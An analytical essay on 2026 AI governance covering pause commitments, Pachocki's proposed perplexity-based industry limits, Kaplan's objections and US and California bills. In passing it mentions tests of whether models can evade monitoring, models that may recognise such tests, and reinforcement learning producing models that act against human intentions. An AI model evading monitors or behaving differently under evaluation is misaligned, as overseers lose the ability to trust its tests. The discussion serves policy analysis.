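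In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. The organisers of a statement criticising Anthropic cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). OpenAI had already reserved the right in its framework to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Abbott and Snidal describe for conduct standards. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff, while most of the safety benefit goes to others and disappears if rivals carry on.

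Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals with target dates. In February 2026, it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October. Anthropic chooses these goals, judges whether it has met them and may change them, so the roadmap can easily keep pace with technology but cannot bind the company against its own interest.

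Outside checks have limits. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, unusual access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. But readers cannot check whether the evidence supports those conclusions, and even METR found much of it open to several interpretations.

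### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

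Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts a passage one word at a time and gives the four words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and their geometric mean is the fourth root of that, about 0.35. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, or about 2.83, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.83 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1.

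Researchers usually publish the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In the example, the loss is 1.04, the natural logarithm of 2.83. According to Stanciuc, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 has a perplexity of about 2.7 and the newest models are below about 2.2. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, a perplexity of about 2, according to a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

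A limit based on text prediction is attractive because the measure does not saturate as an exam does. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful for measuring progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could take effect early.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each company divides text differently. Two models could predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but if one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to be in Pachocki's window although it is no better. Davidmanheim raises this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI staff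 replied that a limit could adjust for it, for example by measuring loss per word.

Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a fair limit would need a common passage that no company had trained on. Pachocki's proposal would therefore need a trusted body to keep the passage secret, update it and administer the test, even though the result is a single number.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argues loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it misses everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

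| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Outsiders cannot reproduce these scores because the index includes Anthropic's private benchmarks, but a gap of 22 points at the same loss is too large for the choice of benchmarks to explain.

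Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss gets worse but the finished model stays as strong. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same criticism in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are even easier to game, though he agrees that a developer could deliberately sabotage this one.

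The remaining objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the delay to find better ways of training.

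These objections are strong against a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki did not propose one. His "other measurements" could cover the finished model, though he has not specified them. Kaplan suggests three: a general capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also place independent auditors inside companies.

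Each of Kaplan's measures has a weakness that loss lacks. Benchmarks saturate, models may recognise a test of their ability to evade monitors, and there is no agreed way to measure research speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three indicators, which are the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the use of compute. The company proposes to report them itself and have outside evaluators check them. A combination would be harder to game than any one number, but companies would then have to agree on how to weigh the parts, the kind of negotiation in which the OSI committees kept adding options.

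Stein-Perlman makes a more basic criticism. If companies limit the models they train but keep improving their algorithms, they can advance very quickly once the limit ends. He would prefer limits on total compute. Anthropic's disclosure may make that remedy harder too, because, as backslashN worries, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

### Narrow and broad bills

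Legislatures are considering both stricter versions of California's approach and a much larger role for government. Anthropic's draft federal bill is one of the narrower proposals. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company's evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main safety bill already in Congress.

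The version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act released in November sets a federal minimum standard, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It also treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more powerful AI, as a new category of catastrophic risk.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the broadest proposal. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department. Reason magazine argues in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach systems already in use. If that is right, its thresholds are already out of date, even though the bill has not become law.

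California has moved towards broader regulation. After the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to write new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the recommendations that followed in November, under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap AI's use in building more powerful AI.

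Defenders of narrow laws worry about acting too early as well as too late. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) applies a version of this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, to AI. SB 53 addresses it by requiring companies to publish evidence that later lawmakers can use. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face incident weakens this case, since a law meant to gather evidence did not require a report of it. But a lower reporting threshold would fix that without the rest of the California package.

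### A common trigger or a licence

Compute thresholds will probably remain in law for several years, because governments can copy them easily and no replacement is ready. But the tenfold decay every 15 months is faster than most of the revisions measured earlier. The quickest certificate rule took 108 days, and depended on a few browser makers who could act without a legislature. By the end of 2028, at least one of the EU, California and New York will probably have lowered its threshold or added a test based on spending or measured ability. If none has, and the strongest models still exceed the thresholds, the decay will have mattered less than Ho and colleagues' estimate implies.

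A shared capability limit is a conduct standard, and companies are more likely to agree to publish measurements than to stop at a shared limit. Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure with its own figures within twelve days, though no law required either. Each company gave up some secrecy by publishing, but a company that stops could lose its place in the market. A common limit will therefore probably stay voluntary and vague until a government or a large customer enforces it. It would be strong evidence against this view if two rival companies, with no legal duty to do so, each delayed a model for months because it reached the same published limit.

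A full licensing regime would supply that enforcement, since an agency could refuse a model as a browser refuses a certificate. Its weakness would be the approval process. Kaplow's reasoning supports detailed rules for questions that come up often and rarely change, but a licensing agency would judge a small number of models by tests that change with each generation. Late technical standards disrupted both the FAA's 2017 aircraft rules and the EU's duties for high-risk AI. Regulators required by law to approve each model from a fixed date will probably face the same choice between postponing the requirement and improvising criteria.

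An agency would find it easier to license developers than to approve each model. It would check a developer's security, monitoring, incident reports and ability to shut a model down. Those requirements change more slowly than tests for dangerous abilities, and one licence could cover several models. Emergency powers over individual models could deal with cases the licence missed. This prediction would be wrong if an agency published usable criteria for approving individual models by its legal deadline, then decided most applications within about three months without exempting the most capable models.
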